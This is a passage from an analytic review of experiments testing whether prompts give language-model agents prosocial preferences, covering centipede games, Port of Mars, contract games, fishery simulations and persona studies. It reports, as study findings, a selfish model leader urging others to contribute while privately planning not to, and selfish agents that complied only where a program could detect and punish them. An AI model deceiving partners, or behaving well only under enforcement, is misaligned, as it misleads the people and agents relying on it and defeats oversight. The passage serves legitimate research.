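| 29° to 32° | B takes on turn 4 | Nobody takes |
| 32° to 35° | A takes on turn 5 | Nobody takes |
| Above 35° | B takes on turn 6 | Nobody takes |

Saponara and colleagues tested eight models: four of OpenAI's GPT models, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 4. The researchers described each of the six turns to a model as if the game had reached it, so the models didn't play each other. They switched off step-by-step reasoning and read the chance of taking from the model's next-word probabilities. They did this first with no orientation in the prompt, and then with each of 56 SVO profiles from the human sample. Each profile consisted of six choices on the SVO questionnaire and the resulting angle. The researchers then averaged the results over the profiles,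 giving more weight to the common ones, to produce an artificial population they could compare with the human one.

Without a profile, most models were nearly deterministic. GPT-5.4 took the pot from the third turn on, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end version. Most models played almost the same way in both versions, although people did not. The gap between a model's probability of taking and the human probability averaged 0.32 in the zero-end version and 0.46 in the fair-end version. With profiles, it fell to 0.24 and 0.28. Calculated for each model and then averaged, the reductions were 25% and 36%.

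A lower error is weak evidence of a preference, though. A model that always takes or always passes is far from a mixed population, so almost anything that makes its choices more varied will bring it closer. In the zero-end version, a player that tossed a coin on every turn came closer to the human figures than every model with profiles except Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the fair-end version, five of the eight models did better than the coin-tossing player.

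The relation between angle and behaviour is better evidence. Saponara and colleagues pooled all eight models and fitted a curve for each turn that gives the probability of taking at each angle. The table shows the probabilities calculated from their coefficients at 8° and 37°, two of the most common angles in the human sample.

| Turn | Zero-end, 8° | Zero-end, 37° | Fair-end, 8° | Fair-end, 37° |
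|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

The higher angle made taking less likely everywhere except on the last turn of the zero-end version, where passing would leave both players with nothing. There it made taking slightly more likely, as it should for an agent that wants the other player to have points. A model that only associated "prosocial" with "pass" would have passed more on that turn too. That increase is probably the study's best single piece of evidence that the models responded to consequences and not just to the tone of the profile.

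The size of the response is harder to interpret. On the last turn of the fair-end version, B chooses between 180 points for itself with 60 for A, and 140 each. An altruist switches to the equal split at 26.6°. The pooled curve crosses 50% at about 13° and falls so gently that the chance of taking the 180 is still one in three at 37°. But pooling models that each switch abruptly at different angles also produces a gentle slope, so the comparison with 26.6° has to be made model by model.

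A stated angle also affected play in a much longer game, with meetings, trade and accidents. Slumbers and colleagues used Port of Mars, a game designed for human groups in which five players keep a Martian settlement running. The settlement's "system health" starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round. If it reaches zero, everyone dies and nobody wins. Each round, a player can split 10 blocks of time between the settlement, which gains one point of health per block, and resources that lead to points for that player alone. An average of 5 blocks per player on the settlement offsets the regular loss. Accidents such as dust storms do further damage and become more frequent as health declines. Some "dirty" cards give a player points but harm the settlement.

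Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash controlled all five players in each group, whose angles were −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. The −15° player spent about 3 blocks a round on the settlement and the 60° player about 7. The −15° player averaged 10 points and used 60% of its opportunities to play a dirty card, while the 60° player averaged 4 points and used 20%. Players with low angles also rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered. The group survived in 81% of games, and in 71% when Slumbers and colleagues removed the meetings.

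The prompt gave every player the goal of earning more points than the others. It also mentioned keeping the settlement alive, but the rules did not reward players for spending more on this than their neighbours did. The 60° player still gave up points for the group, so the angle had an effect despite a competing goal in the same prompt.

In further runs with a designated leader, Slumbers and colleagues found that a −15° leader would urge the others to put the settlement first while planning to contribute very little itself. This looks like a selfish goal, since a model that only imitated a competitive tone would presumably have sounded competitive in the meeting too. The evidence is weaker, however, because a single call to the model scripted the whole conversation for all five players. That call included every player's angle and an instruction not to mention the players' personalities. A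 separate call produced the leader's plan.

### A weight on the group's total

Huang and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting agents that value others' payoffs. Contracts can use fines, transfers or bans to make selfish agents behave well, but they argue that this doesn't always work, based on the economic idea of contractual incompleteness. Suppose two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require an agent to contribute something, but if nobody can observe effort, it can't require hard work instead of a token contribution.

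Their theorem generalises the example:

1. The world may be in any of several states, and a contract can only distinguish some groups of states from others. It has to apply the same rule to every state in a group.
2. In some groups, the outcome with the highest total payoff differs from state to state, so no single outcome is best throughout the group.
3. Assume that under every possible contract there is some chance of a state in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium for selfish agents. In other words, at least one agent would gain by departing from it.
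4. In such a state, every equilibrium among selfish agents has a total below the best one. In all other states, they can at most equal the best total. Their average over all the states is therefore below what was possible.

If the smallest possible shortfall is $\gamma$ and the least likely state has probability $p_{\min}$, the average loss is at least $p_{\min}\gamma$.

The proof is short because the third step assumes most of the conclusion. Its importance therefore depends on how often that assumption holds. Huang and colleagues show that it holds in social dilemmas where nobody can prove that an agent defected, or where the largest possible fine is smaller than the gain from defecting. In the 3/0/4/1 prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains an agent 1 point, so selfish agents still defect if the maximum fine is half a point. If each agent also values the group's total with weight $\lambda$,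 it cooperates without a fine only if $\lambda > 1/2$, the threshold given earlier. With the half-point fine, an agent that cooperates gives up only half a point and adds 2 to the total, so $\lambda > 1/4$ is enough (if the fine itself doesn't count towards the total). A weak contract and a modest concern for others can therefore produce cooperation together when neither would be enough alone.

The theorem is about agents that already have a given $\lambda$. Its companion result, that a high enough $\lambda$ makes the best outcome an equilibrium, also assumes that the agents can tell which outcome is best. Huang and colleagues ran experiments on the separate question of whether a sentence in a prompt can turn a language model into such an agent.

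In one of these, they extended the prisoner's dilemma so that each player also chooses high or low effort, which the contract can't detect. Applying their method to the 3/0/4/1 game and multiplying by six to avoid fractions gives the following payoffs against a partner who cooperates with high effort.

| Agent's choice | Agent's points | Partner's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, high effort | 16 | 16 | 32 |
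| Cooperate, low effort | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Defect, high effort | 22 | −2 | 20 |
| Defect, low effort | 20 | −2 | 18 |

Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast) played thirty such games five times each. Selfish agents were instructed to maximise their own payoff, prosocial agents were instructed to maximise the group's total, and default agents received neither instruction. Huang and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of games in which both players cooperated with high effort, the outcome with the highest total payoff.

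There were also three contract conditions. In the first, the players chose without an agreement. In the second, they negotiated a written agreement that nobody enforced. In the third, a separate model translated the agreement into a program that could fine players, transfer points between them or replace their moves, but couldn't observe their effort. The table has the averages for the five models.

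| Contract | Selfish instruction | Default | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Written, not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Enforced by a program | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

The selfish column may be more informative than the prosocial one. An agreement that nobody enforces doesn't change the payoffs, so a selfish agent should ignore it, and four of the five models with the selfish instruction did so in every game. (GPT-5.4 Mini was the exception, at 52%.) When a program enforced the agreement, selfish agents cooperated in about 82% of cases, but the pairs reached the best outcome in only 39% of games because they kept their effort low. An agent with a stable selfish goal would behave this way, complying only where the program could punish it.

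A stag hunt with the same effort choices gave a similar result. Without a contract, efficiency was 15.1% for selfish agents, 28.1% for default agents and 100% for prosocial ones.

Huang and colleagues also used the two instructions in a version of the GovSim fishery, with six prosociality settings labelled p0 to p5. The number is most probably how many of the five agents are prosocial, because that count has six possible values and the researchers say their experiments cover mixed groups. If so, p0 is an entirely selfish group and p5 an entirely prosocial one.

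Averaged over the contract conditions, moving from p0 to p5 increased the group's catch by about 120 tons, out of a maximum of 600 if the fish reliably double. The lake also lasted about four months longer, and the share of catches that counted as over-usage fell by 31 percentage points. A written agreement without enforcement added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts added nothing, partly because the agents set limits far below what the lake could support and then kept them. They renegotiated demonstrably inefficient contracts in only 12% of the rounds when one was in force.

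The catch and the survival time are more informative here than the efficiency score. In this version of the fishery, the score compares the total catch with the amount that would have been sustainable given each month's actual stock. Five agents who empty the lake in the first month take 100 tons against a benchmark of 50, and the later months add nothing to the benchmark because no fish are left. The formula as written gives them 100%. This may be why selfish groups without a contract scored 84% although their lakes lasted only about six months on average.

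### Preferences without an instruction

A prompt would have less to do if models already put weight on others' payoffs. Huang and colleagues estimated that weight from how default agents played ordinary two-action games without contracts. Their statistical model assumes that an agent chooses an action more often the more it gains from it, once $\lambda$ times the group's total counts as a gain. With $\Delta$ for the advantage of cooperating in these terms and $\beta$ for how decisively the agent acts on it,

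$$P(\text{cooperate}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}.$$

They scaled each game so that its largest payoff was 1 (or −1). In the 3/0/4/1 game, this makes $\Delta = -0.25 + 0.5\lambda$.

| Model | Estimated $\lambda$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 4.10 | 3.28 to 10.00 |

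Four of the five models have $\lambda$ estimates at or near zero. GPT-5.4 Mini's would have been negative if the method had allowed it, because the model played more competitively than self-interest explains. GPT-4o's estimate of 4.1 is clearly higher, but it is imprecise. In the 3/0/4/1 game, a $\lambda$ of 4.1 with the estimated $\beta$ of 0.50 implies that GPT-4o cooperates 71% of the time, but so does a $\lambda$ of 10 with a $\beta$ of 0.19. The data are consistent with either a moderately altruistic model or a very altruistic one that acts more randomly, and Huang and colleagues treat 4.1 as a lower estimate.

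The centipede results agree in part, since Gemma 4 31B took the pot at nearly every opportunity by default and GPT-5.4 took it from the third turn. But $\lambda = 0$ describes how default agents play when nobody has proposed an agreement, and it isn't a stable property of these models. In the extended prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced agreement raised Gemma's efficiency from 0% to 100% and GPT-5.4's from 0% to 93%. The agreement changed no payoffs, so no fixed value of $\lambda$ can explain how the models played both with and without it.

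Asking models about their preferences worked no better. When Saponara and colleagues gave the models the SVO questionnaire, the answers depended on the wording. Angles tended to be higher when the prompt asked the model to predict a participant's choice than when it asked for the model's own, and GPT-5.4 went from a self-interested score to a prosocial one. Listing the nine options in reverse order lowered the average angle, though GPT-5.4's angle rose. On average, a model's angle had no detectable relation to its default play in the centipede games.

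All of this is compatible with the view that a prompt can set a preference, and one finding supports it. Agents explicitly instructed to be selfish or prosocial were generally more consistent across contract conditions than default agents. The instruction may supply a goal that the default model lacks. Saponara and colleagues similarly conclude that conditioning on SVO is useful because models can map a preference profile onto choices, whether or not they have stable preferences of their own.

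### Labels, orders and stated rewards

After the six choices and the angle that expressed a preference, the profiles in the centipede experiment gave the matching label, such as prosocial or individualist, and added that the model "must act accordingly" in other tasks. A model could therefore ignore the numbers and choose what the label suggests. The fitted curves can't rule this out, because a logistic curve is always smooth and would hide a jump at 22.45°, where the label changes from individualist to prosocial.

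A second version of the prompt cast the model as an expert predicting what a participant with the given profile would do, without giving the model a preference of its own. Saponara and colleagues got broadly similar improvements from both versions, and the expert version matched people best in the zero-end game. A model can therefore produce the same relation between angle and behaviour by predicting someone else's choices, so the relation alone doesn't show that the model has adopted the preference. This may not matter to a designer who cares only about the choices.

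With SVO profiles, GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best in the fair-end game, with an average error of about 0.1. Yet it almost always failed a comprehension question that only required reading from the payoff list how many points B gets if A takes on the third turn. If it also misread the payoffs when choosing, it couldn't have weighed them, and its close match to the human figures could come from some cruder link between profiles and taking. However, it may have handled the payoffs better when choosing than when answering questions about them.

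In Port of Mars, every player's prompt listed the four SVO categories and their boundaries next to the player's own angle. In the sample outputs that Slumbers and colleagues print, players often start from their category. One player notes that −15° makes it "Competitive", infers that it should put its own outcomes first, and spends 2 blocks on the settlement. Only 0° and 15° share a category, so the label could explain a difference between players at any other two angles. The prompt also contained worked examples of spending decisions, with amounts from 1 to 8 blocks and phrases about minimal contributions that reappear in the sample outputs. These examples may have influenced investments between 3 and 7.

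A comparison with people in the same study suggests that the model acted on what a description conventionally implies. Slumbers and colleagues gave the model descriptions of four cultural outlooks from earlier research on Port of Mars. Over a game, model players given the two communitarian outlooks spent 32 and 34 blocks on the settlement, and those given the two individualist outlooks spent 17 and 13. The human groups with these outlooks all spent between 47.5 and 52.5 blocks, with no significant difference among them.

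The instructions that Huang and colleagues used raise the question of obedience more directly, because they correspond to the two ends of the scale, $\lambda = 0$ and an unlimited $\lambda$. A model can follow either by looking at one number for each outcome, its own payoff or the total, so it never has to decide how much of its own payoff to give up for a given gain to the group, which is what a weight is for. The 99.5% result shows that the models could find the outcome with the highest total and chose it when instructed to, but it doesn't show what they would do with $\lambda = 1$.

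Other instructions came close to the same result without mentioning anyone's welfare. A sample prompt for games with a written agreement gives the terms, followed by the sentence "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms." Default agents, which had no prosocial instruction, reached 88.7% in this condition. The negotiation that came first may account for some of that, but the result shows how far cooperation can rise when a model is simply told to keep its word.

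The fishery prompt gives the agent the goal of maximising the group's catch, but it also states that if the agent catches 10 fish and the others catch 40, "you get 50 as reward". The selfish prompt uses the same example with a reward of 10. In the terms that McKee and colleagues borrowed from social psychology, this changes the given matrix as well as the effective one. A perfectly selfish agent that believed the statement would also maximise the group's catch. The fishery results are therefore good evidence that the models pursued the reward described to them, but they can't show that the models valued what other agents received.

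A defender of the view could reply that a designer needs only obedience. If a model reliably applies a stated weight because the prompt orders it to, it makes the same choices as an agent that has that weight. This seems right, so an order in the prompt isn't enough to refute the view. But the reply depends on the model being able to apply intermediate weights, and the only evidence for this so far is choices that a label could have produced.

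### What a graded test would need

A good test would separate the effect of the weight from the effect of its label. The last turn of the fair-end centipede game suits this because B only has to compare two outcomes and needn't guess what A will do. B can keep 180 points and leave A with 60, or accept an equal split. Changing the size of the equal split changes the weight at which an altruist should accept it. The table gives the predicted choices for three angles.

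| Equal split | Weight needed | Angle needed | Agent at 15° | Agent at 35° | Agent at 55° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 each | 0.09 | 5.2° | Splits | Splits | Splits |
| 140 each | 0.50 | 26.6° | Keeps 180 | Splits | Splits |
| 125 each | 0.85 | 40.2° | Keeps 180 | Keeps 180 | Splits |
| 100 each | 2.00 | 63.4° | Keeps 180 | Keeps 180 | Keeps 180 |

Both 35° and 55° fall in the prosocial category, so a model that follows only the label would treat them alike, but the two angles should lead to different choices when the split is 125 each. A model that maximises the total would accept every split except the last, since only 100 each gives the pair less than the 240 points they would otherwise share. An agent that dislikes being ahead could make the same choices as an altruist, so the test would show a graded trade-off but not which kind of concern produces it.

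The prompt should omit both the label and the order to act on it. Separate runs could pair a profile with the wrong label, such as "prosocial" for the choices of an individualist. If behaviour followed the word, the numbers would have had little effect on it. Each model would also have to read the payoffs correctly before its choices counted, and each would need its own curve. Reading probabilities directly from the model keeps the compute low because it needs few repetitions.

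The estimation method of Huang and colleagues could serve as a second check. They used it on models with no prosocial instruction, but a researcher could also state a weight of 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 in the prompt and then estimate $\lambda$ from the resulting play. If a prompt sets a preference, the estimate should rise with the stated value. The games would need a range of thresholds, since otherwise a change in $\beta$ could be mistaken for a change in $\lambda$, as it can for GPT-4o.

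Their extended prisoner's dilemma already contains a suitable case. Against a partner known to cooperate with high effort, high effort lowers the agent's own payoff by twice as much as it raises the total. That ratio is the same in every game built with their recipe, so the agent should choose high effort only if its $\lambda$ is above 2. With $\lambda = 1$, it should cooperate with low effort, although this would count as a failure on the efficiency measure. If a model instructed to use that weight chose high effort, it would look more considerate than its instruction required, but the choice would be evidence that it wasn't using the weight.

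## The view that a prompt only assigns a role

According to the role-play account of prosocial prompts, a model usually follows the label in its prompt and ignores the numbers beside it, as it could have done in the centipede game and Port of Mars. The payoffs then matter about as much as they would in a story about the character the prompt describes.

An agent playing a role should behave differently from one with a preference. If the role is generous, the agent should stay generous when the payoffs change, even past the point where a moderate weight on others' payoffs would favour selfishness. Its behaviour should also depend on names and labels that don't affect the payoffs, such as whether the prompt calls the other player a friend. A new instruction should turn cooperation on or off, because stock characters are usually either kind or ruthless, while a weight can take any value. However,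 an abrupt switch alone doesn't show that the agent is playing a role, because a perfect maximizer would also switch abruptly, at a point set by the payoffs.

### Philanthropists and equities traders

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) wrote fifteen short prompts for GPT-3.5. Three described altruists (one begins "You are a selfless philanthropist"), three described cooperative people, three competitive people and three selfish people. The remaining three were controls, including "You are a helpful assistant" and a blank prompt. None of the prompts mentioned payoffs, so each could be used in any game.

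The model played six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars. It also played a dictator game, in which one player decides alone how much money to give the other. Phelps and Russell randomly varied irrelevant details such as the names and order of the options.

| Role | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
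| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The averages follow the descriptions in both games. The review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) cites the fact that selfish players still cooperated, and more than competitive ones did, as a sign of how complex prompting is. But this order would also make sense if the players had these preferences. A selfish player doesn't mind its partner earning money and may profit from cooperating for a few rounds, while a competitive player wants to finish ahead.

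The dictator game gives the role view more support. Altruistic players typically gave half, which is what people expect of a decent person, and Phelps and Russell found no significant difference here between altruistic and cooperative roles. If each dollar given up reaches the partner, an agent with a fixed weight on the partner's money should keep everything when that weight is below 1 and give everything away when it is above 1. Giving half therefore counts against a fixed altruistic weight, but not against every preference, because an inequity-averse agent with a guilt weight above 1/2 would also give half.

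In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner was one of four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit for tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. In all three versions of GPT-3.5 that Phelps and Russell tested, the odds that players given a cooperative role would cooperate were roughly four to six times higher with the constant cooperator than with the constant defector. Results for the other roles varied by version. Altruists in the two earlier versions cooperated less with defectors, but in the latest, from November 2023, they cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner. Selfish players also adjusted to their partner in the earlier versions, but not significantly in the latest. Competitive players adjusted clearly in only one version.

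The latest version therefore came close to what Phelps and Russell had expected from the prompt's wording alone: altruists who cooperate with anyone, cooperative players who reciprocate, and competitive players who mostly defect. But altruistic preferences could explain both the earlier and the later altruists. With these payoffs, cooperating with a constant cooperator costs a player 2 dollars and gives the partner 5, so it requires a weight of at least 0.4 on the partner's payoff. Cooperating with a constant defector costs 3 dollars and gives the partner 4, so it requires a weight of at least 0.75. An altruist with a weight of 0.5 should therefore stop cooperating with a defector, while one with a weight of 0.8 should continue.

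No role, in any version, cooperated at a significantly different rate with the constant defector than with the tit-for-tat partner that opened with a defection. A strict tit-for-tat player would cooperate in one round of six with the constant defector and in three of six with the tit-for-tat partner. A selfish planner would have even more reason to treat them differently, since one cooperative move is enough to get the tit-for-tat partner to cooperate. The models seem to have reacted more to the partner's opening defection than to anything it did later.

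Phelps and Russell also instructed the model in their prompt to make decisions consistent with its role, which is a direct request for role play. They used only one set of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, so they couldn't show whether any of these characters would act against its role if the payoff for doing so were large enough.

### Personas and payoff tables

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested personas and payoffs together. They wrote 53 environmental policy scenarios for four players. An industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government leaves industry alone or regulates it, an activist saves resources or campaigns, and citizens buy cheap products or green ones. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, and the same model plays all four parts in separate calls.

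The main measure was how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. In 41 "Green-dominant" scenarios, everyone choosing the green option is an equilibrium, but everyone choosing the other option is not. In one of these, a carbon tax makes pollution unprofitable. The reverse is true in 12 "Tragedy-dominant" scenarios, such as one where a trade embargo leaves factories without the parts for clean production.

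Each scenario came in four forms. The players either had personas (a few sentences about their interests) or didn't, and they either saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices or had to infer the incentives from the story. With five runs per scenario, each percentage below is based on 205 runs for the Green-dominant scenarios and 60 for the others.

| Scenarios and model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs visible |
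|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green: Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Green: Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Green: Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Green: Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Tragedy: Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Tragedy: Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Tragedy: Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
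| Tragedy: Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The most striking results in favour of the role view come from the scenarios whose payoffs rewarded environmentally harmful choices. There, no model with personas reached an equilibrium in any run where it could see the payoffs. Only the two Qwen models reached one often, and only with visible payoffs and no personas. Mistral never reached one in these scenarios, although adding personas halved its rate in the Green-dominant ones. Llama's rates hardly changed.

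Some of the models' explanations also sound like role play. In one scenario with hidden payoffs, Qwen2.5-7B was given the role of an industrialist who preferred profitability. It wrote that polluting would be more profitable in the short term, but chose clean production, citing its role and corporate responsibility. The model was apparently playing the kind of responsible executive found in company reports rather than the one described in its prompt.

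The choice could mean giving up many points. Manoranjan and Gaikwad print the industrialist's payoffs for a debt crisis, another Tragedy-dominant scenario. In it, polluting earns between 6.5 and 15.5 points more than clean production, depending on what the others do. The industrialist gets 15 points when nobody takes the green option and 3 when everybody does. This isn't a social dilemma in the usual sense, because one player does much better when everyone is selfish.

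Removing the persona also changed the agent's goal, which is a serious problem for the study. The prompt without a persona called the agent "a player in a strategic game" and told it to choose a best response to the others' expected actions. It also described both options with the same sentence about Nash equilibrium, whereas the industrialist with a persona chose between maximizing profit through lax pollution controls and accepting lower margins for clean production. The difference between 0% and 90% therefore combines the effect of a persona with that of an order to play strategically. A supporter of the role view could argue that a strategic player is also a role, but then the study has no condition without a role and can't show what roles do to an agent that would otherwise follow payoffs.

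Qwen2.5-32B's results in the Green-dominant scenarios add to this doubt. Without personas, its rate fell from 96.1% to 16.6% when it could see the payoffs, even though they favoured the green options. Manoranjan and Gaikwad describe agents without personas as more responsive to payoffs, but an agent that followed the payoffs correctly should have reached an equilibrium in these scenarios too. The model may have had trouble using the payoff table, or it may have imitated a hard-headed strategist regardless of the payoffs.

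The equilibrium rate also poorly measures how individual agents respond to payoffs, because all four must choose correctly for a run to count. If each agent independently chose its best option 80% of the time, the group would reach the equilibrium in only 41% of runs. If the activist always campaigned, the group would never reach an equilibrium in which the activist does not campaign, even if the other three followed their payoffs perfectly.

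The same study also reports the share of runs in the Tragedy-dominant scenarios in which all four players chose the green option, against their own interests, and this measure gives a different result.

| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 31.7% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.3% | 0% | 18.3% | 0% |
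| Mistral-7B | 58.3% | 0% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 0% | 26.7% | 0% |

Personas made agents choose green more often when the payoffs were hidden. When agents could see the payoffs, unanimous green choices disappeared in all four models, including Llama, which had looked almost unaffected. At least one agent per group must have chosen differently while its persona stayed the same. In one such run, Qwen2.5-7B played the industrialist, cited payoffs of 15 and 14 for polluting, and polluted.

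Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report that over 99% of the equilibria reached by agents with personas were green. This adds little, because in their statistical comparison they counted every equilibrium in a Green-dominant scenario as green and every one in a Tragedy-dominant scenario as a tragedy. They separately counted the runs in which nobody took the green option and reported zero throughout, even where Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 54 of 60 runs. Either those equilibria were mixtures of green and other choices, or the count is wrong.

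### Stories, scores and backstories

*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) offers a cleaner test of labels, because it keeps each game's payoffs the same while changing whether the players are friends, chief executives, industry leaders or colleagues competing for a promotion. As Phelps and Russell summarise the results, GPT-4 mostly followed the logic of each game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated at the maximum rate between friends and at the minimum in the other three settings. In one of its explanations, GPT-4 gave the lack of a second round as a reason to cooperate, since a friend who defects would have no chance to repair the damage, although in game theory the lack of a second round is a reason to defect.

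The role view fits well when an agent's behavior is all-or-nothing and depends on one word of background. But people also care more about friends than about business rivals, so the word may have led the agent to give more weight to the other player's payoff. The order effects in the SVO questionnaire are harder to explain by a change in concern, because listing the options in reverse order shouldn't change how much the agent cares about the other player.

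Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, used personality scores in place of characters. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a standard questionnaire for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), each scored from 1 to 5. All three models scored about 4.3 for agreeableness, compared with 3.7 for people. The models then played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, 100 times against each of five fixed strategies.

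Telling a model its own scores made it more cooperative. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with partners who always defected or moved at random, and earned less as a result. Without the scores, GPT-5 had often cooperated until the last round and then defected. With them, it cooperated nearly 100% of the time with partners who were willing to cooperate. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a prompt sets a preference, because the scores came from the model's own answers. If they had measured a preference that was already guiding its play, repeating them should have changed little. The model apparently acted agreeably because the prompt described it as an agreeable character.

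Sakai and colleagues then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others unchanged. Agreeableness had the largest effect. With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any partner. An agent that always defects earns 14 points over ten rounds against tit for tat, while one that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last earns 32. An agent that knows it is facing tit for tat should prefer the 14 only if it counts each point its partner earns as a loss of more than one point of its own. A selfish agent that reasoned backwards from the announced last round, expecting its partner to do the same, would also always defect, but GPT-5 hadn't played that way by default. The models' behavior at the low setting looks more like a caricature of a disagreeable person than like self-interest.

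Sakai and colleagues tested only three levels of agreeableness (1, about 4.3 and 5), so the drop to zero doesn't establish that the effect is all-or-nothing. A weight that grew steadily with the score could produce the same results if cooperation started between 1 and 4.3. Only tests at scores in that range, with more than one set of payoffs, would show whether the weight grows steadily.

They describe the effect as a "behavioral bias" and doubt that the models took on the traits in a human sense. They also argue that the models weren't simply matching words to actions, because agents with personality scores still adjusted to their opponents. This argument is right, but it doesn't rule out role-playing, because an agreeable character in a story also stops trusting a cheat.

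Full backstories had less effect than the role view might suggest. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty personas for four small open models, each with a name, age and history. One was a 21-year-old who believes the best in people, and another was a charming man who always looks for profit. The agents played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, choosing to split or steal, again for 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Before each choice, the agent exchanged a remark in Portuguese with its partner, which GPT-4.1 mini controlled.

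Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Personas that Leon and colleagues classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently, as the role view predicts. "Analytical" personas took advantage of a cooperative partner most often, ahead of "self-interested" ones, but only two personas were analytical, and one of those was a man who loves risk. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Two of the four models, phi4 and Ministral, split in every round of most sessions, although a quarter of the personas were self-interested. A model's default behaviour can evidently override a selfish backstory.

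The partner had no fixed strategy, so a friendly persona may have cooperated more because its remarks made the partner friendlier. Ministral often announced its decision at the end of its remark, which let the partner respond to that decision in the same round.

### When a role amounts to a preference

Defenders of the preference view can accept much of this evidence, because people also express their values through roles. A good nurse may attend to a patient because that is what nurses do, without comparing the patient's comfort with her own, and still care about the patient. We might doubt that she cares if she lost interest as soon as someone changed her job title, or if she would give up an hour to relieve a slight discomfort but not a minute to save a life.

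If an agent keeps to its assigned role when the prompt is reworded, and gives up more when others have more to gain, the role does everything a designer would want from a preference. No one could distinguish the two from a record of the agent's choices. Economists usually infer preferences from choices without asking what produced them.

This reply depends on the agent's behavior in the role changing with the payoffs. A rule such as "always cooperate" can be a real value, since some people keep their promises whatever the consequences, but it isn't a weight. A designer who knows an agent's weight can calculate what it will do with payoffs that nobody has tried. The designer can't tell from the words "compassionate social worker" how much she would give up for a stranger, and so has to find out by experiment, possibly again for each new model.

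The studies differ in how much they can say about this.

| Study | Did the payoffs change? | Did wording change while payoffs stayed the same? | Levels of one trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phelps and Russell | No, apart from the switch to a dictator game | Yes, three descriptions per role | One |
| Manoranjan and Gaikwad | Yes, but so did the story | Yes, seven versions of the personas | One main version and a few variants |
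| Lorè and Heydari | Yes, four games | Yes, four settings | None |
| Sakai and colleagues | No | Only the trait scores | Three |
| Leon and colleagues | No | Yes, twenty personas | None |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven versions of the prompt. One renamed the industrialist a "Business Leader", and another added an instruction to maximize the numerical payoff and use the persona only for style. The average scenario produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes across all the versions. The seven versions could have been the best test of whether a label alone changes behaviour, but this average doesn't separate the effect of a synonym from the effect of a new goal. An agent with a preference should also change its behaviour when the prompt gives it a new goal.

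Some evidence suggests that agents can respond to a character and to payoffs at once. GPT-4 followed the logic of most games but made an exception for friends. Saponara and colleagues' result on the last turn of the zero-end centipede game also supports this. Agents with personas abandoned unanimous green choices when Manoranjan and Gaikwad showed them the payoffs. These results count against the strong claim that roles simply override incentives.

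However, none of the studies measured how many points a persona would give up to act well. Showing an agent its payoffs for the first time gives it new information but doesn't change how much it loses by acting well. A direct test would keep the industrialist's description and the story fixed and change only the payoff table, so that producing cleanly meant giving up 1, 5 or 15 points. It would also record each player's choice separately. An industrialist that gave up 1 point to produce cleanly but polluted rather than give up 15 would be weighing its profits against something else. If it switched at about the same number of points under other descriptions of the same character, calling this a role would make no practical difference.

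## The view that agents lack foresight, and the universalization prompt

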